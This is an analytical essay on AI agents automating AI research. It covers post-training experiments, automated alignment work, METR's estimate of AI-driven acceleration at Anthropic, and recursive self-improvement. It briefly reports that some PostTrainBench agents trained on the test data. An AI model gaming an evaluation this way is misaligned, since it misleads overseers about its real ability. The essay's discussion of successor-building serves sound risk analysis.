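They did it in four stages, all with known methods. Supervised fine-tuning took the best of the models that led to the final one to 49.7, under the shorter answer limits that applied during the campaign. Reinforcement learning took it to 61.7. The agents then merged models, which means averaging the numbers inside them, and sometimes pushed the result further from the base model than training had. If $\theta_0$ stands for the base model's parameters and $\theta_m$ for the merged model's, the new model is

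$$\theta = \theta_0 + f\,(\theta_m - \theta_0),$$

with $f$ between 1.2 and 1.3. This brought the score to 65.5. Finally, they had the merged model answer many problems several times, kept the shortest correct answer to each and trained on those, which brought it to 66.1.

The best evidence of skill in the campaign comes from the second stage, when an agent read the answers that its fine-tuned model had failed to finish. Most of those on logic and code had fallen into loops, repeating the same text until they hit the length limit. Reinforcement learning did not help. The agent worked out that the tests on those tasks made the model choose the most likely next word every time, while training let it choose partly at random, which rarely leads to loops. So it changed the training program to produce a quarter of the practice answers by always choosing the most likely word. An engineer who knows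 what healthy training looks like would do the same, and no human suggested it. On a small set of check questions, the loops fell from 86 to 18, and the model's overall score later rose from 49.7 to 57.3. The other three agents copied the change within hours.

The campaign cost about $11,800, but only $1,074 of that went to the agents' use of Claude. The model's score passed 60 after about $2,400 of spending, and the last six points cost about $8,000.

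Those last points came slowly because the agents had stopped trying new things. Within the first hour, all four had chosen the same public collection of worked reasoning as their main source of training data, which supplied between 76% and 87% of the public data in each agent's first mixture. None of them ran a controlled comparison with another source. The agents had 447 datasets to choose from, looked at 43 and used 27. One agent later noticed that every model on the team descended from that collection. It trained a new line of models on other data, but dropped them when they scored lower. The agents were also careless about whether the answers in their data were correct. One noticed that some answers looked like noise and planned a filter to remove them, but never ran it.

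### What the help was worth

PostTrainBench and Athanor used different tests, so their scores don't establish that agents caught up with professional teams in the seven months between the studies. Agents scored 23.2 against the teams' 51.1 in PostTrainBench and 67.3 against 66.5 in Athanor, but Athanor's agents also ran a newer model and had far more computing power. Jobs in the Athanor campaign held GPUs for 3,086 GPU-hours, about 300 times what PostTrainBench allows for one model. Athanor's agents had a harder goal, though, because their model had to be good at six things at once and at hidden versions of them.

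Athanor's agents also started with working code for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and merging. With default settings and no research, this code raised the base model's score on the visible tests from 16.1 to 36.4, about 40% of the way to the vendor's score. On the hidden tests, it got 30% of the way. Other software scheduled the agents' jobs, saved every model, ran the tests in the background and notified the agents when a result arrived. When the hosting platform took back three of the four servers during the campaign, the agents resumed from their records and lost little. In PostTrainBench, an agent would have had to build all of this within its ten hours.

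Two other studies better show how much such help improves results. Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *AutoTrainess*, turned what experienced engineers know about training into tools and rules. The tools check the data before training, set which training program the agent uses, save a sample of the trained model's answers for inspection, and log every attempt. On PostTrainBench, the tools and rules raised GPT-5.4's score from 23.2 to 26.9 and that of DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a weaker model, from 12.1 to 19.6. Lim, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI*, gave Claude Opus 4.6 a journal, a library of training know-how and a second agent to examine its models. On three tests, Claude closed 75% of the gap between the base model and the official one, compared with 49% without this help.

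Yu and colleagues conclude that post-training takes more than coding skill. They are right that an agent can write good programs and still ruin a training run, for instance by packing training examples into sequences incorrectly. But their agents lacked know-how that people could write down and give them, so the gap is a weak obstacle. Agents may also soon have this know-how without being given it. Zhou and colleagues report that earlier versions of Athanor, which prescribed how agents should plan and get approval for experiments, held stronger agents back more than they helped.

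The tools in these two studies improved results a good deal, but by far less than the gap between PostTrainBench and Athanor. The rest of the gap probably came from a better agent and 300 times as much computing, but nobody has run an experiment to measure how much each contributed.

Athanor's agents had no teacher model to query, but their training data included worked reasoning that a stronger model had written. The publishers of that reasoning had put it online for free. The agents therefore depended on research that other people and models had already done. A builder in the real world could use the same data, so this dependence doesn't make the result less worrying.

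### Carrying out experiments and choosing them

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, claims that Claude can match or beat skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment but is still well behind them at choosing goals. One piece of evidence is a test Anthropic gives each new model. Claude gets code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

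The speedup multiple depends heavily on how wasteful the starting code was, and Anthropic warns against reading it as a speedup of real training. The comparison with a person on the same task is more useful, and it shows a very large improvement. But in this task the code is timed and run against a list of checks, so an agent can tell immediately whether an idea worked.

The company also gave agents a problem from AI safety, namely how well a weak model can supervise the training of a stronger one. In the test described in Anthropic's *Automated alignment researchers*, the weak teacher had half a billion parameters and the strong student 4 billion. Let $W$ be the teacher's score, $C$ the student's score when it trains on correct answers, and $S$ its score when it trains on the teacher's imperfect ones. The measure of success is the share of the gap that a method recovers,

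$$\frac{S - W}{C - W}.$$

Two researchers spent seven days improving four published methods and recovered 23%. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five days, a combined 800 hours, and recovered 97%. The agents proposed their own hypotheses, designed every experiment and shared their findings with each other. Their work cost about $18,000.

That is closer to research than speeding up code is, but people had chosen the problem and how to score it. Anthropic also points out that success on this task can be measured, unlike success in most current AI safety research, so the agents could keep trying things until their score improved. The gain did not carry over cleanly to a production-scale model. The Decoder put this more bluntly in the headline of *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*, which states that the results vanished in production.

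The results of a later project transferred better. According to Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* (August 2026), agents working on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 closed 65% of its safety gap within 60 hours, while the released version had closed 72%. The agents mostly chose methods already popular in the literature and refined them. For one problem, the habit of flattering users, 98% of their proposals used the same published technique. Similarly, the agents in the Athanor campaign were good at refining a method but tried few different ones.

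Anthropic has tried to measure judgement more directly, using 129 moments in its researchers' Claude Code sessions when the researcher had gone in an unhelpful direction. Each model received the work up to that point and suggested a next step. A separate Claude, using a record of how the session ended, then compared the suggestion with what the researcher had done. It rated Claude Opus 4.5's suggestion better in 51% of cases and Mythos Preview's in 64%.

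Anthropic picked these moments because the person had chosen badly, so 64% is less impressive than it sounds. On another 127 moments where the person had chosen well, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. If a researcher's day had equal numbers of both kinds, the best model would have the better idea in about two cases out of five. The judge also knew how the human's choice turned out, while nobody carried out the model's suggestion. The rise from 51% to 64% is better evidence than either number alone, because both models were tested on the same moments. The test covers only the next step in a project somebody has already chosen.

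Lim and colleagues looked at a different part of judgement, the decision to abandon an approach. They analyzed 1,338 attempts at PostTrainBench and compared each training run with the one before it. Agents changed their training method, source of data or order of stages in only 74 of 3,557 cases, or 2.1%. The first choice followed from which agent it was more than from the task. Claude Code usually began by adjusting all of the model's parameters, and OpenAI's Codex usually by adjusting only a few. (The paper calls the agents reliable at carrying out training, although about a third of the attempts never launched a run that the researchers could verify.)

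More knowledge did not fix this. When a second agent reviewed the work and made suggestions, the main agent adopted all 22 that fitted its current strategy and none of the 21 that would have changed it. On the programming test, it wrote a script for reinforcement learning, as the reviewer had advised, but never ran it. Yet when a person told the agent halfway through to switch strategies, the final score was up to 17 points higher than when the agent continued from the same point without that instruction. So the agents could carry out the better strategy but didn't decide to. This weakness may be easy to fix, since a scaffold could include a rule that forces a change of strategy whenever progress stops, though nobody seems to have tested one.

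The hardest test comes from Kirgis and colleagues, who asked whether agents can do open-ended research. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026, a leading machine-learning conference, and gave each question to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect when the data in a table no longer resembles the data a model learned from. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for its own use of Claude, and GPUs for experiments. Researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results as they would any submission.

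They rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The engineering had gone well. The agents read the literature, repaired broken GPU environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers, and the only technical fault that needed human help was a bug in their scaffold. Nine of the eleven collaborators the researchers polled in advance had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they could not resolve.

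The agents' choices were the problem. Their first ideas resembled the original authors' ideas, but they abandoned them after quick tests on small or artificial datasets. The persona agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent tried a few signals that did not work and concluded that no such signal would, which its reviewer called "a huge leap". AI reviewers pointed out many of these faults over about fifteen rounds of revision. The agents responded by adding caveats to their claims, and finished with more than half of their budget for Claude unspent. Repeating one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol in a different scaffold produced a similar result.

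Two papers are a small sample, and the graders, who had answered the same questions themselves, knew that an AI had written the work. The standard was also high, since the original authors had spent months on their questions and many engineers who build AI systems for a living could not write an acceptable NeurIPS paper in six days. But the faults the reviewers describe are basic, so I doubt a blind reviewer would have accepted either paper.

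Anthropic and its critics mostly agree on these facts but disagree about how much they matter. Anthropic argues that progress in AI rarely comes from brilliant ideas. It says people mostly make something bigger, see what breaks, fix it and try again, and that agents are already good at this. A few people with good judgement could therefore direct a huge amount of automated work. Critics argue that agents that can't tell a dead end from a setback will waste most of that work. The disagreement is hard to settle because, as Kirgis and colleagues write, nobody knows how much of frontier development depends on open-ended research rather than on raising a well-specified score.

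### Where coding skill is enough

The dispute matters less for successors than for the speed of AI progress in general. A successor has to be capable and unrestrained to be dangerous in the way that worries theorists of mild optimization, but it does not have to be original or better than every existing model.

Coding skill alone is enough for that, because the successor may be just an existing model in a scaffold, with a simple instruction to maximize a score. Someone who could fix the web form could build it, and so could most current coding agents. The builder needs access to a capable model but doesn't need to know how to train one.

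Post-training a small open model takes machine-learning engineering as well as general coding skill, but little that current agents lack. Athanor's agents clearly had the engineering skill. Public recipes and data removed much of the need for research judgement, and cheap experiments reduced it further. The agents ran 500 jobs and fully tested 174 models, so they could be wrong most of the time and still make progress. The resulting model was far weaker than Claude Opus 5.5, which the agents ran on, and this limits its use as a successor. Larger open base models exist, and the steps for training them are broadly the same. But the engineering is harder and each attempt costs more, and Zhou and colleagues did not test larger models or other model families.

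Pretraining a frontier model takes more than coding skill. Agents can do a growing part of the engineering. For example, when a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs at Anthropic, Claude found the one debugging setting responsible in about two hours, which would normally take a person two or three days. But no public experiment has had agents plan and carry out a frontier training run. They couldn't make 174 versions and keep the best, as in the Athanor campaign, because training Llama 3.1's largest version took about 10,000 times as many GPU-hours as that whole campaign. The builder has to choose well in the first try or two. Small trials can guide the choice, but somebody has to judge which results will hold at full scale. Some won't, as with the supervision method that recovered 97% of the gap on a small model.

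## How much does AI coding speed up the leading companies' own AI development?

When AI companies train frontier models, people direct the work while agents write much of the code, run experiments and look for bugs. Agents that code well can therefore speed up development of the next model, even if none could build it alone. The time saved depends on how much of the work is coding and how long everything else takes.

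### The work that stays slow

Suppose that a fraction $f$ of a project's time goes into work that AI makes $s$ times as fast, and that the rest takes as long as before. The project then takes $(1-f) + f/s$ of its old time, so the speedup is

$$\frac{1}{(1-f) + f/s}.$$

If $f = 0.6$ and $s = 8$ (illustrative values, not measurements), the coding in a 100-day project falls from 60 days to 7.5. The rest of the work still takes 40 days, so the project finishes in 47.5 days, about 2.1 times as fast as before.

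Making the agent faster at coding would help very little. At 80 times the old speed, the project would take 40.75 days, and with instant coding it would take 40, a 2.5-fold speedup. In general, the maximum speedup is $1/(1-f)$, which is known as Amdahl's law. Having AI do another kind of work would help more. If the eightfold speedup also covered half of the remaining 40 days, the project would go 3.3 times as fast.

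Some of those 40 days go into research judgement and others into waiting. A training run that needs 1,000 GPUs for a week takes a week however quickly someone wrote the program. If the company has only 1,000 GPUs to spare, the next run has to wait, and faster coding makes the queue longer. These limits aren't completely rigid, because an agent that makes training code more efficient frees GPUs for other experiments, and good judgement means fewer wasted runs.

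At Anthropic, human review became a bottleneck as engineers produced more code, and the company reports that its staff now generate far more ideas and tools than it has the capacity to pursue. It has started to automate review by having Claude read each proposed change. Anthropic calculates that this would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its chat site, so people still need to look for the bugs Claude misses.

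The formula assumes that people do the same work as before, in the same proportions. Anthropic's own figures show that they don't.

### What the companies count

Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its main codebase in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before Claude Code launched in February 2025. The company's leaders have given figures of 90% or more, but those include scripts and experimental code. None of these figures measure how much time engineers saved. Claude counts as the author of 100 lines whether an engineer spent an afternoon specifying and checking them or got them with one sentence.

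The second figure is output per engineer. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Elsewhere in the same article, Anthropic gives the baseline as 2021 to 2025, which makes some difference because output was flat until the end of 2024 and then began to climb. Most of the rise is recent. Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, puts output at 2.5 times the baseline in the last quarter of 2025 and 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026.

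This eightfold increase is in how much code engineers produce per day, so it can't be used in the formula as $s$, which is how many times faster they write code. In the example, engineers who write code eight times as fast finish projects only 2.1 times as fast, so they produce only 2.1 times as much code per day. Even instant coding would raise that to only 2.5 times. If output really rose eightfold, then either engineers are doing a different mix of work or the same work now takes more lines.

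In April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of API errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to make them. The fixes were surely useful, but they didn't save four years of labor, because nobody would have assigned an engineer to the job for that long. Anthropic itself calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity.

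To avoid this problem, the company asked 130 of its research staff about projects they would have worked on anyway. In March 2026, the median respondent estimated that Claude Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they could have without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* points out that, taken literally, the claim means Anthropic would value the AI as much as having every technical employee do four hours of equally good work in each hour. People may mean something weaker, perhaps that certain tasks take a quarter of the time. METR (2026) asked about speed and value separately in its survey of technical workers, because people who work faster with AI often take on tasks that weren't worth doing before.

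People are also bad at judging their own speed. In METR's early 2025 experiment, open-source developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. The tools are much better now, so the slowdown is out of date, but developers may still misjudge the effect. METR (2026) made similar criticisms of an earlier staff survey at Anthropic, citing its sample size, coarse questions and framing.

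By October the staff estimates had reached 12, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The figure came from informal polls about an unreleased model on Slack, the company's messaging system. METR treated it as very weak evidence because people had put little effort into their answers and an individual's gain is not the same as the company's overall gain.

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, published in September 2026, estimates how much of the company's AI research and development Claude "leads" under human supervision. The index rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so the level is somewhat suspect, but a consistent bias would not explain such a steep rise.

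A share of the work is also different from a speedup. If the index measured shares of working time, and the work that Claude leads took no time at all, the formula would give at most $1/0.74$, or about 1.35 times the old speed. Any larger effect would have to come from work that people lead with Claude's help. The trend in Claude's share may matter more than its current level. Benjamin Todd, whom thezvi quotes, extrapolates from Anthropic's data that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027, with near-full automation plausible by the end of that year. This extends a trend of a few months by more than a year, and the tasks that Claude took over first were probably the easiest to hand over.

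There is less evidence about OpenAI. In September 2026 it announced that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks of a few days under human direction. Its next goal, also mentioned in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, is an AI researcher by March 2028. The technology writer Ramez Naam was unconvinced. In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?*, also from September, he read OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. His reading is a good reason to doubt that OpenAI's models are about to replace its researchers, but a weaker reason to doubt that they help, because a model can save a researcher hours on code without getting better at completing a whole research task.

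### From lines of code to research

Kwa tried to work out what eight times as much code would mean for research. He began with a standard formula from economics, in which a researcher's output $Y$ depends on the quantity of code $q_n$ and the quantity of everything else $q_o$:

$$Y = q_n^{\beta}\, q_o^{1-\beta}.$$

$\beta$ is the share of time that researchers spent on coding before AI. If the amount of code rises by a factor of $M$ and everything else stays the same, output rises by a factor of $M^\beta$. With $M = 8$ and $\beta = 0.5$, researchers get 2.83 times as much done.

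This formula, unlike the one for fixed proportions, lets code partly replace other work. For example, a researcher might write five quick programs to test five ideas instead of spending a morning deciding which idea is best. Kwa varied how easily code can replace other work and found that the gain stayed between 2.75 and 2.91 over most of the range he considers plausible. If code is a poor substitute, researchers must be coding at least 23 times as fast to produce eight times as much code, which frees a lot of time for everything else. If it is a good substitute, they code only about five times as fast but spend most of the day doing it. He can also rule out strictly fixed proportions, because code output could then have at most doubled.

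This robustness is partly luck, because it depends on $M$ being close to $e^2 \approx 7.4$. The result isn't robust to changes in $\beta$, which Kwa set at 0.5 because that was roughly the median of the values that people he asked found reasonable. The same formula gives 1.9 with $\beta = 0.3$ and 4.3 with $\beta = 0.7$. Kwa acknowledges that a more thorough analysis should vary $\beta$.

The bigger concern is that a line of code may be worth less than it used to be. When Kwa assumed that AI helps less with high-stakes code than with low-stakes code, the gain fell to between 2.3 and 2.7. AI may also use more lines to do the same job. In METR's early-2025 experiment, the changes developers made with AI were longer by a factor of between 1.22 and 2.57. Kwa's central estimate, admittedly a rough one, is that Anthropic's code is 1.83 times as long as it needs to be. That would shrink the eightfold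 rise to 4.4-fold and the gain to about 2.

Some of the extra code may also be barely useful. Kwa's examples from METR include building a web page to show the dependencies between a project's tasks, and redoing all of a project's statistics for a single sanity check. He cites Tom Cunningham's term for such work, "Cadillac tasks". These luxuries take little effort with agents, and people find them fun to build.

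Kwa's central estimate of the gain per researcher from coding agents alone is about 2.5. This is his own opinion, and some of his colleagues at METR dispute it. The estimate leaves out any help Claude gives with reading, writing or thinking.

Getting from researchers to research as a whole requires computing power, because a lab with twice as many researchers and the same number of GPUs does not make discoveries twice as fast. Kwa borrows a rough rule from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

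$$\text{speed of research} = (\text{labor})^{0.55} \times (\text{computing})^{0.45}.$$

Under this rule, when researchers get 2.83 times as much done, research goes only 1.77 times as fast. Kwa's central estimate of 2.5 times as much work per researcher would make research about 1.7 times as fast, and doubling its speed would take about 3.5 times as much. If the October staff estimate of 12 times were right, research would be going almost four times as fast as without AI.

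### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR (2026) addressed the question by looking at how fast Anthropic's models improve. METR's researchers worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. They received test scores of unreleased models, measures of training efficiency, computing budgets, headcounts, internal surveys and code counts, and they interviewed about 15 key staff. In a few cases Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it access to their models.

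METR's main conclusion is that in October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true factor were closer to 1.3 or 3.

The clearest public evidence comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests into one number. METR found that the index rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. The 95% confidence interval, 1.5 to 2.8, covers statistical error in the comparison. METR's overall judgement, a range of 1.3 to 3, also allows for the possibility that the index is misleading.

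Anthropic had already published a lower figure of 1.7 with a smaller model, Haiku 5.5. METR's figure is higher because it includes unreleased models, three of which finished training between July and October. These models make it hard to argue that progress jumped once, at Mythos Preview, and otherwise continued at the same rate. One could argue this from the released models alone, thezvi notes, and outsiders can't test the unreleased ones. The slope also depends heavily on a few data points, since it covers only the models a company finished in one year.

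Rapid progress can have causes other than AI doing research. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* lists several for Mythos Preview's jump in the spring. Anthropic had been behind its rivals on the index and might have just caught up. It might also have increased its training computing by an unusually large amount, which would produce a jump that the company could not keep repeating.

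METR is confident that the computing power used for training doesn't explain the acceleration. Anthropic uses more of it every year, which probably accounts for a good deal of its progress. But if computing power keeps growing at the same rate, progress should continue at about the same rate too. Computing power would have had to start growing faster to explain the acceleration, and METR found that it had not.

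According to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, a hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration, but METR did not think these could explain why it has lasted. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors.) METR's best guess is that AI use accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. It thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025, so this estimate does not apply to the whole year.

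Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) suggests reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, as another possible cause. It found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures of AI ability and attributed it to these models. They can't easily explain METR's result, though, because companies were already releasing them during the earlier period that METR used for comparison. They could contribute only if the technique began to improve AI ability faster after October 2025.

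If Anthropic is progressing at twice its old pace and 80% of the increase comes from AI, it would be progressing at about 1.2 times the old pace without AI. AI therefore makes it about $2/1.2 \approx 1.7$ times as fast, so a year of progress at October's pace would take about 20 months without AI. With the same 80%, METR's range of 1.3 to 3 times the old pace would mean that AI makes Anthropic 1.2 to 2.1 times as fast.

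The middle figure is close to what Kwa's model gives when combined with Greenblatt's rule. This is mildly reassuring, but it could easily be a coincidence. Kwa used code from the second quarter, while METR's figure is for October, and the two would not have matched with a different guess for $\beta$. METR's figure also covers all use of AI, not just coding. Coding probably accounts for most of it, because Anthropic described the earlier gains as concentrated in engineering, but neither source gives a separate figure for coding.

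### How far to trust the estimate

METR's full report ran to about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from it, and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including most of the reasoning behind the 80%. METR was free to publish its overall conclusions, but it admits that readers have to rely on its judgement much more than would be ideal.

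Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the decision in a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that revealing exactly what drives the speedup would be commercially sensitive and might give other companies a roadmap for going faster. The concern about a roadmap is fair if METR is right, but it also means that outsiders are least likely to see the most useful evidence. McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and he promised a report within weeks with Anthropic's analysis of its speed of progress.

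The redactions matter more because METR's researchers disagreed about the evidence, much of which had several plausible interpretations. On the other hand, they had not expected to find a large acceleration, which makes their change of mind after seeing private data more convincing. Greenblatt had predicted a speedup of only 1.15x to 1.3x for the year, according to thezvi.

The most serious doubt is that the index measures well-specified tasks, whose answers a computer or a language model can grade. Reinforcement learning works best on these tasks. Progress may have accelerated less on messier work, such as choosing research directions, where nobody can write down in advance what a good answer looks like. Anthropic's models could therefore be getting better at engineering twice as fast as before while their research judgement improves at the old rate, in which case the slow part of the formula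 would stay slow.

METR lists other reasons why its estimate might be too high. Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look more impressive than it is, and causes other than AI may explain more of the speedup. The estimate could also be too low, because some growth rates had recently risen again and gains on the index have sometimes understated how much models' real-world abilities improved.

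METR also reviewed Anthropic's August risk report and concluded that the report understated the acceleration at the time, according to the agency story on NDTV. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) reports that Anthropic told investors on 10 November that it had met its threshold for AI research, based on the models it expects to build.

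### Can the speedup feed itself?

A one-time doubling would be a large gain for Anthropic, but it would not by itself make progress keep accelerating. The greater worry is a loop in which better models speed up research and faster research produces better models sooner. Whether this loop accelerates depends on how much each improvement helps the researchers and how much harder the next one is to find.

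Suppose that each step up in ability multiplies what researchers get done by $a$, and that the following step takes $b$ times as much research. Using Greenblatt's rule, and holding computing fixed, the following step takes

$$\frac{b}{a^{0.55}}$$

times as long as the one before. If each step doubles what researchers get done, then $a^{0.55} = 1.46$, so steps come faster only if each is less than 46% harder than the last. Without the computing bottleneck the exponent would be 1, and the loop could gather pace until each step was twice as hard as the last. The shortage of computing therefore makes a runaway loop less likely, though it doesn't rule one out.

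METR's findings bear on $b$. It saw no strong diminishing returns, and no significant bottleneck in algorithms, data or computing that would stop further progress over the next 12 months. This would be alarming if it were firm, but METR says it isn't confident in the result, and its picture of the bottlenecks changed several times as more details came in. Anthropic also redacted the analysis. An evaluator with 11 weeks could easily miss a limit that the company itself won't notice until it reaches it.

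Computing power is also growing, and Kwa estimates that it triples each year. Under Greenblatt's rule, that would make research about 1.6 times as fast every year even if AI helped no more than it does now. If computing power grew eightfold over two years and the gain per researcher from AI reached a factor of 3.5, research would go about 5.1 times as fast as it would have gone at the start without AI. AI would account for a doubling, and additional chips for the rest.

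People still lead most of the work. METR understood that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, although Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life". Agents that post-train small models without help are an early version of this ability. In the example at the start of this section, AI sped up 60% of the work eightfold, and the project went 2.1 times as fast. If agents also learned to do most of the choosing and checking, so that the eightfold speedup covered 95% of the work, the project would go 5.9 times as fast. People would then have little left to do, and most of the remaining delay would come from waiting for GPUs.

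## Why are the profitable skill and the successor-building skill so nearly the same?

Coding probably brings in about half of Anthropic's revenue, and Anthropic's models also use this skill to do much of the work on the next model. Other skills could be profitable without helping to build AI. A language model that was superb at contract law, for example, might make its developer rich without saving the developer's engineers any work.

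The two skills may be nearly the same for at least four reasons. AI systems are software, so building them requires coding. Computers can check code automatically, which makes coding easy to train. Developers want good coding models for their own research. Coding revenue also pays for the computing that the next model needs. All four reasons could be true, but some would keep the two skills similar for much longer than others.

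### AI systems are software

The program that trains a language model can be short. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy published one for teaching, called nanoGPT, with about 300 lines for the training loop and another 300 for the model. It can reproduce the smallest version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, in about four days on eight GPUs. An agent that can find a file in a payroll program, change a line, run the result and read the error message can do the same with nanoGPT. A frontier company's code is far larger, but much of the extra code handles queues, storage and monitoring, which banks and online shops also need.

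If this explanation is right, every improvement in general programming should also help with building AI. Anthropic's account of its own work fits this. Its staff began by writing all their code themselves, then copied short snippets from chatbots, then used agents that could edit whole files, and now have agents that run code and delegate hours of work to other agents. Customers bought the same products at each stage. In Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark traces this path from chatbots to autonomous agents and argues that the likely next step is models that build their successors.

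The fact that AI is software explains most of the overlap in engineering but very little of any overlap in research judgement. A builder can't learn from nanoGPT's 600 lines which data to use, or whether a disappointing result comes from a bad idea or a bad setting. Agents in the post-training experiments were already competent programmers, but they improved when somebody gave them that kind of know-how.

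### Code is easy to check

Developers can quickly improve a model's skill through reinforcement learning if a computer can check the quality of the work. Programs often come with tests that can do this. SWE-bench, a well-known software engineering benchmark that Anthropic cites, gives a model the code of a real open-source project and a real bug report. The model has to write a fix that passes the project's tests. Developers can build practice problems the same way from any past bug whose fix came with a test.

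Take the web form that rejects the surname O'Brien. The developer gives the model the code and the complaint, and keeps back some tests that check whether the form accepts apostrophes and still refuses a blank name. The model makes eight separate attempts. A program runs the tests on each and awards a reward $r$ of 1 if all of them pass and 0 otherwise. One common training method, group relative policy optimization, then compares each attempt with the rest of its group:

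$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma_r},$$

where $\bar r$ is the group's average reward and $\sigma_r$ its standard deviation. If two of the eight attempts pass, each success gets $A = 1.73$ and each failure gets $A = -0.58$. Training makes the steps in the successful attempts more likely and those in the failures less likely. Nobody has to read the code. If all eight attempts pass or all eight fail, the model learns nothing from the problem, so the developer needs a large supply of problems at the right level of difficulty.

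In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that it had trained a model called R1-Zero mainly by rewarding correct final answers, and that the model's score on a competition mathematics exam had risen from 15.6% to 71%. But DeepSeek also reported that its main model, R1, had improved little at software engineering, because evaluation took so long that the company had not used much reinforcement learning on it. Training a skill this way therefore requires checks that are fast as well as automatic. The coding agents of 2026 suggest that developers have since largely solved the problem of slow evaluation.

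Machine-learning engineering has an automatic check of its own, the *loss*, which measures how badly a model predicts text. For a text of $N$ tokens,

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}),$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A developer could give an agent a training program and one hour on a GPU, then reward it according to how low the loss ends up. The text used for scoring has to be new to the model. Otherwise the agent could earn its reward by having the model memorize it, much as some of the agents in PostTrainBench trained on the test.

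This check takes much longer than running a test suite. A machine can grade 2,880 attempts in a day if each test takes 30 seconds, but only 12 if each attempt requires a two-hour training run. Developers can use smaller models and shorter runs, but then they may reward tricks that fail at full scale.

If ease of checking drives progress, agents should be best at ordinary coding, somewhat worse at training models, and worst at deciding what to investigate, since nobody can write a test for whether a research question deserves three months of computing. This fits the evidence well, as the agents that attempted the two NeurIPS questions handled the engineering but failed at the research choices.

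Easy checking also helps explain why coding sells. A customer can run the tests herself, so a model that is sometimes wrong can still be useful to her. Someone who asks a model for legal advice may have to pay a lawyer to read all of it. Checking can't fully explain the demand, though, because computers can also check many mathematical answers, and very few people pay for those. Another reason is that millions of well-paid people write code, and their employers want more of what they produce.

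### Developers are their own customers

AI companies employ a lot of programmers. Mint's *How artificial intelligence got better at building itself* reports that coders will pay a lot for Claude and that Claude Code has become indispensable to developers, including Anthropic's own. OpenAI's researchers also use its models heavily. Willison (2026), who blogs about language models, noticed that OpenAI's spending on AI per researcher accelerated sharply in late July. His best guess is that staff had just gained access to the model that OpenAI later released as GPT-6 Astra.

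The stronger claim is that companies train models to code *because* coding speeds up research, which their own use of the models doesn't prove. *AI 2027*, a scenario that the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, is an early and detailed statement of this strategy. In it, a fictional company called OpenBrain concentrates on AI that can speed up AI research, in order to stay ahead of China and its American rivals. Its model Agent-1 is good at many things, especially helping with research, and by early 2026 it lets OpenBrain find better algorithms about 50% faster. OpenBrain releases Agent-1-mini, a cheaper version for the mass market, late that year, after it has already used Agent-1 for research.

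The prospectus that Anthropic filed in October 2026 is better evidence of what companies do than a scenario, which shows only what some well-informed people expected. According to thezvi, who read it closely, the core of the business plan is "closing the loop", and the company claims that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't. Anthropic uses the phrase for a future in which agents can build and train models themselves, so that Claude continuously improves Claude. The filing's own language is more cautious elsewhere.

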